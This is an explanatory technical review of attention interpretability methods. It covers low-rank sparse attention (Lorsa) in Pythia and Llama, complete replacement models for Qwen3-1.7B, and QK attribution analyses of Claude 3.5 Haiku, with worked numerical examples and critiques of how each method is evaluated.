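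Luger and colleagues doubt that a sum of rank-1 heads can approximate every real head well. Most attention functions might fit into two to six dimensions, which researchers have some experience interpreting, but some might need nearly all the dimensions of a head. A possible example of the latter is the head that Haiku uses to choose answers to multiple-choice questions. It also attends to relevant content in sentiment classification and in dialogues, with different features in each case. Luger and colleagues think it probably performs one general function, but they cannot yet describe that function precisely enough to test the description on other text.

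## Low-rank sparse attention in Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B

Multitoken transcoders reuse the original heads' attention patterns, so they cannot explain those patterns. Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) learns its own. He and colleagues trained a Lorsa module for every attention layer of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. The design resembles the wide attention layer that Jermyn and colleagues had set aside, with thousands of heads that are each meant to do one thing. Lorsa limits every head to one output direction and lets only a fixed number of heads write at each position, instead of penalising complicated heads.

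### How a Lorsa layer computes its output

Each head $i$ has a read vector $r_i$ and a write vector $d_i$, and uses a QK circuit $g$. The layer takes the same input as the original attention layer and computes its output at position $t$ in four steps.

1. The QK circuit computes queries, keys and the attention weights $A^{g}_{t,s}$ exactly as an ordinary head does.

2. At each source position, the head computes its value $v_{s,i}=r_i\cdot x_s$. This is a single number, whereas an original head in Pythia-160M computes a vector of 64 numbers.

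3. The head's activation is the attention-weighted sum of these values:

$$z_{t,i}=\sum_{s\le t}A^{g}_{t,s}\,v_{s,i}$$

4. The layer keeps the $K$ largest activations among all its heads, sets the rest to zero, and adds up what the remaining heads write:

$$\hat y_t=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }K}z_{t,i}\,d_i$$

Training minimises the squared error between $\hat y_t$ and the original layer's output. It needs no sparsity penalty because step 4 fixes the number of active heads. He and colleagues also apply a ReLU to the activations, but this changes almost nothing because the $K$ largest are nearly always positive. Lorsa rotates queries and keys through an angle that depends on their position, as Pythia and Llama do to encode word order.

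A multitoken transcoder applies its nonlinearity at the source position, before any information moves, whereas Lorsa selects its active heads at the destination, after attention has combined the values. A token with a large value in a Lorsa head therefore has no effect on the output if the head's total is too small to be among the top $K$.

### Sixty-four heads to a QK circuit

Pythia-160M has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 12 attention heads per layer, with queries and keys of 64 dimensions. A Lorsa head's read and write vectors have $2\times768=1{,}536$ parameters in total, while a QK circuit of the original size has $2\times768\times64=98{,}304$. If every Lorsa head had its own QK circuit, nearly all the parameters would be used to compute attention patterns.

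He and colleagues therefore let groups of 64 heads share one QK circuit. The Lorsa for one Pythia layer has about 6,000 heads and 96 QK circuits, eight times as many circuits as the original layer. Each head's share of its circuit is again 1,536 parameters, which brings the head's total to 3,072, four times the width of the residual stream. About 1% of the heads (64) are active on any token.

The word "head" can be misleading here, because a Lorsa head corresponds to only one term of an ordinary head. The OV matrix of an original Pythia head is a sum of 64 terms, each reading one direction and writing one direction, and all 64 use the same attention pattern. A group of Lorsa heads therefore has the same form as one original head, and the whole Lorsa layer is like an attention layer with 96 ordinary heads. Unlike an ordinary layer, Lorsa selects a few terms for each token. This makes the choice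 of terms matter, because the error is low only if a few terms are enough for each token. The division of an original head into 64 terms is arbitrary, since many choices of $W_V$ and $W_O$ give the same product.

### Tracing an activation to its source tokens

Because $z_{t,i}$ is a sum over source positions, it splits exactly into one contribution per token, $A^g_{t,s}\,v_{s,i}$. He and colleagues call the list of contributions the head's z pattern. Suppose a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later ends with "Harry", and a head that promotes "Potter" has these invented numbers at the last token:

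| Source token | Attention weight | Value | Contribution to $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the text | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| "Harry" | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| "Potter" | 0.30 | 8.0 | 2.40 |
| Second "Harry" | 0.05 | −0.2 | −0.01 |

The activation is 2.50. If the smallest activation in the top $K$ is 2.0, the head is active and writes $2.5\,d_i$. "Potter" contributes 96% of the activation, even though the attention weight is largest at the start of the text.

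Each value can be split further into contributions from transcoder features, as in transcoder circuits that run through ordinary heads. A feature $j$ at the source position, with activation $a_j$ and direction $d_j$, contributes $A^g_{t,s}\,a_j\,(r_i\cdot d_j)$. A Lorsa head can therefore be a node in an attribution graph, much like a transcoder feature. However, it can also switch off when its own input hasn't changed, if other heads push it out of the top $K$.

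The z pattern shows where Lorsa gets its information, which may not be where the original layer gets it. Training compares the two layers' outputs, not their attention patterns. If two earlier tokens carry the same information, Lorsa can read it from one while the original heads read it from the other, without increasing the error.

To study why a head attends where it does, He and colleagues trained SAEs on Lorsa's input. They removed one SAE feature at a time from the query side or the key side, recomputed the attention pattern, and measured its KL divergence from the original pattern. They defined a feature's influence on a head as the largest divergence over a million tokens. This measure finds features that can change where a head attends, but it may rank a feature that does so on one unusual token above one with a moderate effect on thousands.

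### Finer versions of known heads

Researchers had already described several kinds of attention head in language models besides induction heads. Successor heads move from one item to the next, as from "Monday" to "Tuesday", and copy-suppression heads lower the score of an earlier token that the model would otherwise repeat. He et al. searched for Lorsa heads that do the same. To estimate how much a head raises the correct token's score, one of their methods multiplies the head's output by the gradient of that score.

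They found heads of all these kinds and describe them as cleaner and more specific than the originals. They also found heads that attend almost entirely to the first token of the text, a common pattern known as an attention sink. An original head can combine this pattern with other functions, whereas Lorsa can give it separate heads.

The ICLR 2026 version of the paper adds a type of head that He and colleagues consider new, the subtoken induction head. Suppose "Marion" is a single token early in a text, but the tokeniser splits the name when it appears again, so the text ends with the token "M". An ordinary induction head relies on an earlier "M" token, and this text has none. A subtoken induction head uses the spelling of the earlier "Marion" token to promote "arion" as the next token.

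These examples show that Lorsa can isolate functions that researchers know how to look for. Because the search began from particular behaviours, the examples can't establish how many of Lorsa's heads have a clear function.

### Arithmetic and topic heads in Llama

In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues studied prompts such as "36 + 62 =". For each head, they plotted the activation at the equals sign for 100 × 100 pairs of numbers. Six heads active on this prompt had the following patterns:

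| Layer | The head is active when |
|---|---|
| 16 | the first number is between 27 and 43 |
| 16 | the first number ends in 4, 5 or 6 |
| 16 | the first number ends in 6, 7 or 8 |
| 15 | the second number ends in 2 |
| 15 | the second number is between 55 and 99 |
| 15 | the second number is between 38 and 63 |

No single one of these heads identifies either number, but together they narrow each to one possibility. The first number must end in 6 and lie between 27 and 43, so it is 36. The second must end in 2 and lie between 55 and 63, so it is 62. The heads move this information to the equals sign but do not add the numbers. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar division of labor when Haiku does addition.

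The same heads behave somewhat differently in other calculations. The head for a second number ending in 2 responds in subtraction when the smaller of the two numbers ends in 2, and in division only when the second number is 2. Another head, which responds to a second number ending in 4 in addition problems, also has a football team's "4-4-2 formation" among its strongest examples. A description based on one kind of prompt can therefore be too narrow. The plots also show only when a head is active, so establishing that Llama's answer depends on the information the head carries would require an intervention.

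Other Llama heads attend over long distances to words on a single topic. One attends to words about presidents from all later tokens in the sentence. He and colleagues found similar heads for alcohol addiction, dynamical systems, medication instructions and terms of service. They hypothesise that these heads keep the topic available so that the model favours suitable vocabulary.

### Lorsa heads that combine several original heads

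If attention superposition is real, some Lorsa heads should correspond to a function spread over several original heads. To look for this in Pythia-160M, He and colleagues wrote each original head's output as a weighted sum of the Lorsa heads' outputs. The two sets of outputs have nearly the same total, so each Lorsa head's weights across the original heads add up to about 1. They then counted how many original heads were needed to account for more than 90% of each Lorsa head. With weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, for example, the count is two.

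By this count, the appendix shows that about half of the Lorsa heads come mainly from one original head. About a quarter draw on two, an eighth on three and an eighth on more than three, with no clear trend across layers. The main text gives the share of Lorsa heads spread over several original heads as about 25%, while the appendix figures put it at about half. The main text could be using a stricter definition, since about a quarter of the heads draw on three or more. Either number could mislead if quoted without its definition.

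Even the higher figure is limited evidence for attention superposition because, as with Anthropic's single-head baseline, the original heads involved may each be easy to understand alone. If two of them write in the same direction, training rewards Lorsa for covering both with one head, which uses only one of the $K$ active places. The count shows that Lorsa's units often span several original heads, but it doesn't show that each unit is a single function in the original model.

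### Varying the QK circuits

He et al. tested three ways of choosing the QK parameters. Starting from random values gave an FVU of 11.3%. Starting from the original layer's values and training them further gave 11.2%, and keeping the original values fixed gave 12.4%. They conclude that Lorsa learns something about attention that the original parameters do not contain.

Learning new attention patterns improves Lorsa's reconstruction only slightly. With fixed parameters, each Lorsa head must use the attention pattern of one of the original layer's heads, which makes this version similar to Anthropic's single-head multitoken transcoders. It explains 87.6% of the variance, compared with 88.8% when Lorsa can learn its own patterns.

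Lowering the dimension of the QK circuits does far more damage. He and colleagues varied the dimension in Pythia-160M while keeping the total number of parameters at four times that of the original attention layer. Performance fell sharply below the original 64 dimensions, on texts of both 256 and 1,024 tokens. Smaller circuits use fewer parameters each, so the layer could have more of them (192 instead of 48 at 16 dimensions), but the additional circuits evidently did not make up for the lost dimensions.

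This was disappointing because a QK circuit with only a few dimensions would be much easier to interpret. The result is consistent with the suspicion that one attention function can need several dimensions, but the experiment does not measure how many, because several heads shared each circuit.

Sharing QK circuits saves parameters with little loss in performance, but performance deteriorates substantially when there are fewer circuits than original heads. OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, the documentation that the research team provides with its code, therefore recommends keeping the original QK dimension and using at least as many QK circuits as there are original heads.

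Within those limits, users can have many more heads share each QK circuit than in Pythia. The example configuration in the documentation has 65,536 heads and 16 QK circuits, so 4,096 heads share each attention pattern. These heads can read and write different things, but any explanation of where one head attends applies to all of them. A feature that directs a head's attention may therefore have nothing to do with that head's particular function, which is why He et al. regard the shared circuits as a significant limitation.

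### Lorsa and SAEs on attention outputs

He and colleagues compared Lorsa with TopK SAEs on the output of layer 3 of Pythia-160M, varying the number of parameters and the number of active units. Lorsa's error followed a similar trend but was higher. As with transcoders, this is expected, because only the SAE receives the vector it must reconstruct. The comparison is also by number of parameters, and a Lorsa head has about twice as many as an SAE feature, which needs only a read vector and a write vector. An SAE of the same size therefore has about twice as many units to choose from.

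The attention-output SAE is also the natural standard for interpretability. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* examined 30 random live features per layer of GPT-2 small and judged about 80% of them interpretable. One induction feature it found in a two-layer model represents the prediction that "board" comes next because "board" followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

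He and colleagues replaced the human judge with GPT-4o. It read the eight texts on which a unit was most active and wrote a one-sentence explanation of the unit's activity. It then used that explanation to predict the unit's activations on four other strongly activating texts and four random ones. A unit scores well if the predictions match its true activations. They repeated the procedure for contributions from source tokens, using the z pattern to measure these for Lorsa. SAEs have no attention patterns, so they calculated the contributions to SAE features through the original heads.

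The test used 100 heads and 100 features at a time from Pythia-160M. Lorsa scored significantly better in 6 comparisons and significantly worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. If there were no true differences, one or two of the 24 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Some of the nine differences are therefore probably real, but they do not consistently favour one method. He and colleagues describe the result as parity. That is encouraging for Lorsa because its training task is harder, but two methods can also tie if their explanations are equally vague. GPT-4o's scores measure how well a sentence predicts activations, and Paulo and Belrose found such predictions far too inaccurate to replace a transcoder's encoder.

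He et al. claim that Lorsa has a clearer advantage in finding circuits, especially for features that several original heads compute together. A researcher using an SAE has to trace such a feature back through each of these heads, which also do other things, whereas with Lorsa there may be only one head and one z pattern to examine. The evidence consists of case studies and depends on Lorsa's patterns accurately describing what the original heads do jointly.

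### Inactive heads

Despite a search over training settings, most of the heads in He and colleagues' Lorsa modules were inactive, as were most of the features in SAEs on attention outputs. SAEs of the same size on MLP outputs or the residual stream had few dead features when the researchers configured them properly.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, a study from the same group, offer an explanation. They found that attention outputs vary mainly within a limited part of the residual stream. Their measure is the effective rank, which uses the singular values $\sigma_k$ of a large collection of output vectors:

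$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

The effective rank is 4 when four directions have equal singular values, and about 2.6 when one has 70% of the total and the others have 10% each. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, attention outputs had an effective rank of about 2,520 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Across several models, the effective rank was typically around 60% of the full dimension for attention outputs and 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

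A unit that starts with a random direction may therefore point largely into dimensions that the attention layer hardly uses. It is then rarely among the top $K$, and a unit that is not selected receives no training signal. Wang and colleagues instead start every direction inside the subspace where the outputs vary most. For an SAE with 32,768 features on that Llama layer, this reduced the average number of dead features from about 16,100, nearly half of the dictionary, to 4. But the normalised error fell by only 5%, from 0.334 to 0.317, so dead features are not the main reason that reconstruction is imperfect.

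For Lorsa, Wang and colleagues assigned each group of heads to one original head. They initialized the group's read and write vectors in the subspaces that the original head uses, and took the initial QK parameters from that head too. This sharply reduced the number of dead parameters in a Lorsa with 32,768 heads and improved its reconstruction. The earlier test found almost no benefit from starting with the original QK parameters, which suggests that the subspaces matter more. Wang and colleagues say that the causal link between low rank and dead features remains unresolved.

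OpenMOSS now strongly recommends this initialisation, which could affect how Lorsa is interpreted as well as its efficiency. A Lorsa head that starts as part of one original attention head may be less likely to end up combining several, so the earlier estimates of how many Lorsa heads do this may not hold for newer Lorsa modules.

### Shared errors and single layers

Across the layers of both Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa's FVU rises and falls with that of SAEs. In three Pythia layers, He and colleagues also found that the two methods make large errors on many of the same tokens, and that their error vectors tend to point in similar directions.

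They suggest that both methods may miss very rare features, or parts of the output that are too dense or nonlinear to fit a sparse sum of directions. Some correlation would arise anyway, because both approximate the same vectors with a limited number of active units. Whatever the cause, agreement between Lorsa and an SAE is weaker confirmation than it seems, because comparing them will not reveal any part of the computation that both omit.

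Another limitation of Lorsa, shared with multitoken transcoders, is that each module imitates a single layer, so it captures only part of any function spread over several layers. He and colleagues think a cross-layer version of Lorsa may be feasible.

Single-layer modules can still reveal how heads in different layers work together, but early results were mixed. An induction head relies on an earlier head that records, at each position, which token came before. He et al. hoped to find many more such pairs, in which one Lorsa head's output shapes the queries or keys of another, but their first attempts failed. They recovered an induction circuit in a two-layer model by also replacing its MLPs with transcoders. The team later combined both kinds of module in Qwen3-1.7B, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides attribution graphs for that model.

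## Replacing attention and MLPs together in Qwen3-1.7B

A transcoder graph with frozen attention leaves the original attention heads unexplained, and Lorsa alone leaves the MLPs unexplained. When one model combines transcoders and Lorsa, sparse features compute everything that the layers write to the residual stream. OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group that developed Lorsa, has worked towards such a model since 2024. In 2026 it released one for Qwen3-1.7B, a 28-layer language model from Alibaba.

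### Attention-output SAEs and transcoders

An early step was *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), in which Ge and colleagues combined transcoders that replace the MLPs with SAEs on the attention outputs. The SAEs don't replace the attention heads, so the original heads still have to run.

The combination is still enough to build a linear graph because, with the attention weights fixed, an earlier feature affects an SAE feature through each head in the same way that one transcoder feature affects another.

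The SAE features also limit how far an effect can travel before it reaches a node. Kamath and colleagues point out that in a graph with only transcoder features, the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. If each layer has 16 heads, an effect can pass through one of them or bypass attention in each layer, so five layers give $17^5$ routes, or about 1.4 million. With SAE features at every attention output, no edge passes through heads in more than one layer.

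To explain where heads attend, Ge and colleagues multiplied features at the attending position by features at the attended position through the QK circuit, which gives each pair's contribution to the attention score. They applied the method to indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An earlier manual study had identified the important heads for this task, so Ge and colleagues did not need a systematic way to find the heads behind an edge, as a researcher with an unfamiliar prompt would.

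He and colleagues later replaced the attention SAEs with Lorsa in a two-layer transformer. They traced activations through transcoder features and Lorsa heads, then traced attention scores to pairs of features, and alternated between the two steps. This produced a clear graph for induction, including why the second head attends where it does. They found little else, and no interesting graphs that involved transcoder features, which they attribute to the model's limited abilities. Induction depends mainly on attention, so the experiment hardly tested whether Lorsa and transcoders work well together.

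### Two sparse modules in every layer

OpenMOSS calls a model with both replacements a complete replacement model (CRM). Leaving out constant biases, the residual stream at position $t$ after any number of layers is

$$x_t=x_t^{\text{emb}}+\sum_{\ell}\Big(\sum_i z^{\ell}_{t,i}\,d^{\ell}_i+\varepsilon^{\ell}_t\Big)+\sum_{\ell}\Big(\sum_j a^{\ell}_{t,j}\,w^{\ell}_j+\eta^{\ell}_t\Big)$$

The first term is the token embedding. The first sum contains what the active Lorsa heads write, and the second contains what the active transcoder features write. On a single prompt, the error nodes $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ add back what each Lorsa module and each transcoder, respectively, failed to reconstruct. No original attention head remains between two nodes, so an edge is a source activation times a fixed dot product. If the edge leads into a Lorsa head from another position, it is also multiplied by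 an attention weight. The layer normalisation scale is again a constant taken from the prompt.

OpenMOSS introduced CRMs on 12 February 2026, according to its software page, *Llamascopium*. The modules for Qwen are called Llama Scope 2, and Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* dates their release to April 2026. Neuronpedia's page for one layer's Lorsa, *15-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64*, lists about 16,000 heads, of which 64 are active per token. The number of heads is eight times the width of the residual stream, which is 2,048 according to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a separate release of SAEs for Qwen models. Each layer therefore has 16,384 heads, and the whole model has 458,752, of which 1,792 are active on each token. A ten-token prompt so has up to 17,920 Lorsa nodes before pruning, in addition to the transcoder features.

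Neuronpedia lets anyone generate these graphs. It draws transcoder features as circles and Lorsa heads as triangles. For each Lorsa head, it shows the texts that activate it most, the z pattern over their tokens, and the features that contribute most to the head's attention scores.

Neither Neuronpedia's release pages nor OpenMOSS's software page reports reconstruction errors, replacement scores, completeness scores, top-1 agreement or any other measure of fidelity for the Qwen model. Users can therefore explore a graph without knowing how closely the replacement model usually follows Qwen. The pages also do not compare the model with a version that replaces only the MLPs or describe the training data, and the configuration panel for layer 15 shows "No Configuration Found".

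Results from other models suggest that replacing attention as well makes the replacement model considerably less faithful to the original. Even with the attention layers intact, replacing the MLPs in Anthropic's 18-layer model with its largest cross-layer transcoder preserved the original's top token on only about half of a set of fairly hard prompts. A CRM for Qwen has 56 replaced modules instead of 28, and its Lorsa modules compute attention patterns from a residual stream that earlier replacements have altered. In the protein model that Tsui and colleagues studied, performance fell substantially once attention depended on reconstructed activations. Kamath and colleagues had a similar problem when they added multitoken transcoders or attention-output SAEs to their graphs, because errors accumulated until error nodes dominated. Lorsa may do better, but this would have to be measured.

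Even if OpenMOSS reported replacement scores, they would not be directly comparable to those of MLP-only graphs, because original heads have no error nodes and a path can pass through them without lowering the score. Suppose the output depends entirely on one MLP feature, which receives 90% of its input through attention from the embedding of an earlier token and 10% from an error node. The replacement score is 0.90. If a Lorsa module replaces the attention layer and accounts for 80% of what the heads delivered, the score falls to $0.9\times0.8=0.72$, although the MLP part of the graph is no worse and the graph now contains units for attention.

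A fairer test would report the same Qwen model's loss increase, KL divergence and top-1 agreement with only the MLPs replaced, with only attention replaced, and with both replaced. These measurements need only forward passes, whereas graph scores also require attribution over every active feature at every token. Because of this attribution step, Zhuo and colleagues consider 100 prompts a substantial evaluation, even with MLP features alone.

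### From Dallas to Austin

*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) illustrates the release with a graph for a well-known prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", whose answer is "Austin". Anthropic's researchers had traced the same answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In their graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

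The model predicts "Austin" at the token "is", so attention has to bring information from the earlier tokens "capital" and "Dallas". An MLP-only graph shows such a transfer as a single edge that adds up the effects of all the heads along all routes. A CRM instead shows the individual Lorsa heads that the information passes through, each as its own node.

In this example with invented numbers, a feature for Texas is active on "Dallas" with strength 5. A Lorsa head at "is" attends to "Dallas" with weight 0.6, and the dot product of the feature's direction with the head's read vector is 0.8. The feature therefore contributes $5\times0.6\times0.8=2.4$ to the head's activation. Other sources contribute 0.6, for a total of 3.0. If the head's write direction has a dot product of 1.5 with the encoder of a feature that promotes "Austin", the head adds 4.5 to that feature's input, and 3.6 of this comes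 from the Texas feature. A researcher can then investigate why the attention weight was 0.6, which is not possible with an MLP-only graph.

Lin and colleagues show the graph for Qwen without interpreting its nodes or reporting interventions. The graph shows that the tool works on a two-step question, but not that Qwen reaches "Austin" the way Haiku does. Qwen might rely more on a direct association between Dallas and Austin, for example. One could test this in the original Qwen by replacing the Texas features with those for another state and checking whether the answer changes to that state's capital.

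### Attention scores as pairs of features

An attention score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the residual stream at the attending position when the other position is held fixed, and vice versa. If the stream at each position is a sum of features, the score is therefore a sum over pairs. Let $a_i$ be the activations at the attending position $t$, where the head forms its query, and $b_j$ those at the attended position $s$, where it forms its key. Then

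$$\frac{x_t^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,\frac{d_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,d_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}+\text{bias and error terms}$$

As with the edges between transcoder features, each term is a product of activations on this prompt and a number that depends only on the weights. In models with rotary position encoding, that number also depends on the distance between the two positions.

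Kamath and colleagues' prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue" provides a suitable example, though the numbers here are again invented. At the final "Mary", a feature for the name Mary has an activation of 2 and a feature for names of aunts and uncles has an activation of 1. At "Sue", a feature for "the token after Mary" has an activation of 3 and the aunt-and-uncle feature has an activation of 2. The weights give the four pairs factors of 1.0, 0.1, −0.2 and 1.5:

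| Query feature | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: aunts and uncles | Total for query feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2 × 3 × 1.0 = 6.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 6.4 |
| Aunts and uncles | 1 × 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6 | 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Total for key feature | 5.4 | 3.4 | 8.8 |

Neuronpedia lists both pairwise and marginal contributors. The four products are the pairwise contributions, and the totals at the edges of the table are the marginal ones. A marginal contribution is how much the score would change if one feature were removed from one side. For instance, removing the aunt-and-uncle feature at "Sue" would lower the score by 3.4.

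Marginal contributions make a much shorter list, but they do not show which query features match which key features. Suppose the four products were 3.9, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.9 instead. All the totals would stay the same, but this second head would have no special preference for matching "Mary" with the token after "Mary", or aunts with aunts. It would respond to the key features in roughly the same proportion whichever query feature was active. On a prompt where only the aunt-and-uncle features are active, with the same strengths as before, the original head would score 3.0 and the second head 0.9.

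A feature can also matter even when its marginal contribution is zero. If a query feature adds 4 to the score through one key feature and subtracts 4 through another, its contributions sum to zero, but it determines which of the two the head attends to more.

The list of pairs can become very long in a CRM. By the sixteenth layer, the 15 earlier Lorsa modules alone have written up to 960 active features at each position, giving up to 921,600 pairs for one attention score. Any query feature can interact with any key feature, unlike in QK diagonalisation, so the method is useful only if a few pairs account for most of the score.

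### Anthropic's QK attributions

Kamath and colleagues use the same expansion, which they call QK attribution, but apply it to the original heads. Their features come from SAEs on the residual stream of every layer. Their graphs connect features in adjacent layers, and each edge is the sum of the effects through attention, through the MLP, and directly through the residual connection.

To find the heads responsible for an edge, they split the attention effect by head. For a source feature with activation $a_s$ and direction $v_s$, and a target feature with activation $a_t$ and direction $v_t$, the contribution of head $h$ is

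$$a_s\,a_t\,A^h_{t,s}\,(v_t^{\top}W^h_{OV}\,v_s)$$

They call these numbers head loadings. A researcher first uses them to find the heads that carried an edge, then uses QK attributions to find out why those heads attended to that token. Ge and colleagues had no equivalent of the first step.

These graphs capture MLP computation less well than transcoder graphs do, because they represent one feature's effect on another through the original MLP as a gradient. That gradient is measured at one point on one prompt and may not hold for other inputs or larger changes.

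#### Induction and antonyms

For "Aunt Sally", the method separates the two halves of induction. In the first half, attention heads record "Aunt" on the "Sally" token by matching query features for first names with key features for titles before names, such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". Researchers usually describe such heads as attending to the previous token regardless of its content. This match suggests that content also matters here, although Kamath and colleagues did not analyse positional information, which the model would need if the text contained several titles and names.

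In the second half, heads at the final "Aunt" attend to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues stopped the copying by removing aunt-and-uncle features from the keys, but they had to do this in 3–10% of all the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads start to do so in its place. When they fixed the attention patterns of all the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough. Backup heads like these are a problem for any graph made from a single run, because they may contribute little until the main heads fail.

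In the next case, Haiku completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* with "grand". The earlier transcoder graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, but did not explain the reversal. Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads carries these edges. Suppressing features for "opposite" on the query side made Haiku predict "petit" itself or near-synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing features for adjectives on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. The heads therefore depend on a signal that the next word should be an opposite, which the OV circuit alone could not have revealed.

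#### Multiple choice

QK attributions also provide much of the missing explanation for the question about the end of the Second World War. The heads involved generally tend to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, because the constant query-side bias already interacts with those features. Query features that indicate a multiple-choice question strengthen this tendency.

Kamath and colleagues tested the explanation by weakening the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and adding them to the tokens of option A or C. They made these changes only on the key side of the heads, and report that the results supported the explanation. They could not explain how Haiku recognises 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features receive input from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from features on the question, but error nodes obscure the connections between tokens.

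#### Heads that check for agreement

The most surprising case is a yes-or-no question: "The color of a banana is yellow?" Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that Haiku works out the colour of bananas and then compares it with the stated one, as they had expected. Features for plausible properties led to "Yes" and features for discordant statements led to "No", and both received input from rather generic features on "banana". Replacing "yellow" with "red" changed these inputs somewhat, but not in a way that explained the different answers.

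Different heads carried the information for each colour, the concordance heads for yellow and the discordance heads for red. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, and the pair "red" and "banana" does the reverse. Each set then writes its result, match or mismatch, through its OV circuit.

Replacing some of the "yellow" signal with "red" on the query side of these heads moved attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even one such head could flip the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads required stronger interventions than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single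 mismatch is enough to reject it.

The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Features for numbers separated by intervals of five interact with the features for "5" or "6", so Haiku can apparently check the sum without first computing it. The comparison here happens in the attention scores, so a graph with frozen attention would omit it and show generic "banana" features leading to one verdict or the other.

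Kamath and colleagues regard these cases as first attempts and name each head only for its role on the prompt studied. They say more work is needed to find out which properties the concordance and discordance heads can check.

### Original heads and replacement heads

The main advantage of QK attributions is that they explain the original model's own attention scores. If a pair of features accounts for most of a score, that finding applies directly to a head in Haiku, subject to the quality of the SAE. QK tracing in a CRM instead explains the scores of a Lorsa head, which may attend to different tokens than the original heads, so a correct explanation of its attention can be wrong about Qwen. To check such an explanation against Qwen, a researcher would have to remove the same feature from the queries or keys of Qwen's original heads and see whether their attention changes in the same way.

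In return, a CRM offers smaller units. An original head can have several unrelated functions, and a single edge can depend on many heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that, in a model with ordinary attention, it took more than forty heads to account for 80% of the attribution for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". A Lorsa head writes in one direction, so a later feature can receive its output as a single signal. The effects between features are also linear at both the attention layers and the MLPs, unlike in Anthropic's SAE graphs. The advantage is smaller for the QK circuits, because QK tracing gives the same list of features for every head that shares a circuit.

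Both methods explain attention scores, but the model uses attention weights. The softmax turns scores into weights by comparing positions, so the same score can produce very different weights. In the example above, "Sue" has a score of 8.8. If there is only one other position, the weight on "Sue" is 0.88 when that position's score is 6.8 and 0.12 when it is 10.8, although the table for "Sue" is the same in both cases.

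One remedy is to compare two positions and expand the difference between their scores, so that terms equal at both cancel. For example, a query feature's interaction with a constant key-side bias adds the same amount at every position if position encoding is ignored, so it cannot affect where the head attends. The query bias's interaction with key features does not cancel, so it can produce a general tendency to attend to names or correct answers. Kamath and colleagues have the scores needed for this comparison at all positions, including negative contributions. Neuronpedia's description of QK tracing mentions only contributions to attention from one position to another.

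Reconstruction errors affect attention scores twice, because the score multiplies one approximated vector by another. Suppose the features account for 80% of the relevant signal on each side. Pairs of features then account for roughly $0.8\times0.8=64\%$ of the score, and the other 36% involves an error term on at least one side. With SAEs, each error comes from reconstructing the residual stream once, at that layer. In a CRM, it is the sum of the errors from all the earlier Lorsa modules and transcoders, which can reinforce or partly cancel each other. The top-ranked feature pairs may still be the right ones, but leaving out the error terms makes the list look more complete than it is.

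*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, which explains attention without a trained replacement model. It uses a single forward pass of the original model to look for low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another. Its explanations therefore do not depend on how well a sparse module imitates a layer. A CRM depends on such imitation in all 28 layers, but it gives researchers a fixed set of features whose behaviour they can study on other text.

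## Tests against sparse autoencoders

Imitating a layer reduces accuracy and can produce a wrong account of how the layer works, so a replacement layer is only worthwhile if it offers something an SAE does not. Researchers have compared the two on interpretability and on the model's loss. In one small language model with known features, they have also compared how well each recovers those features. Most of these comparisons concern MLPs.

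### Circuits from residual-stream SAEs

An SAE on the residual stream shows which features a model represents after a given layer, regardless of which earlier layer wrote them. This is enough to answer some questions. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), for example, uses SAEs on all eight layers of a small GPT-2-style model and on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B to study what meaning models infer from inputs unlike their training data.

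The list does not show how the layer produced its features. Suppose an SAE feature before an MLP has activation $z_i$ and direction $d_i$, and a feature after it has encoder vector $e_j$. The MLP turns the stream $x$ into $x+\mathrm{MLP}(x)$, so the usual gradient estimate of the first feature's effect on the second is

$$z_i\left(e_j\cdot d_i+e_j^{\top}J(x)\,d_i\right)$$

where $J(x)$ is the MLP's Jacobian at $x$. The first term is the effect through the residual connection, and its dot product is fixed. The second is the effect through the MLP, and it changes with the input because $J(x)$ does. Removing this dependence was the main reason why Dunefsky and colleagues studied transcoders.

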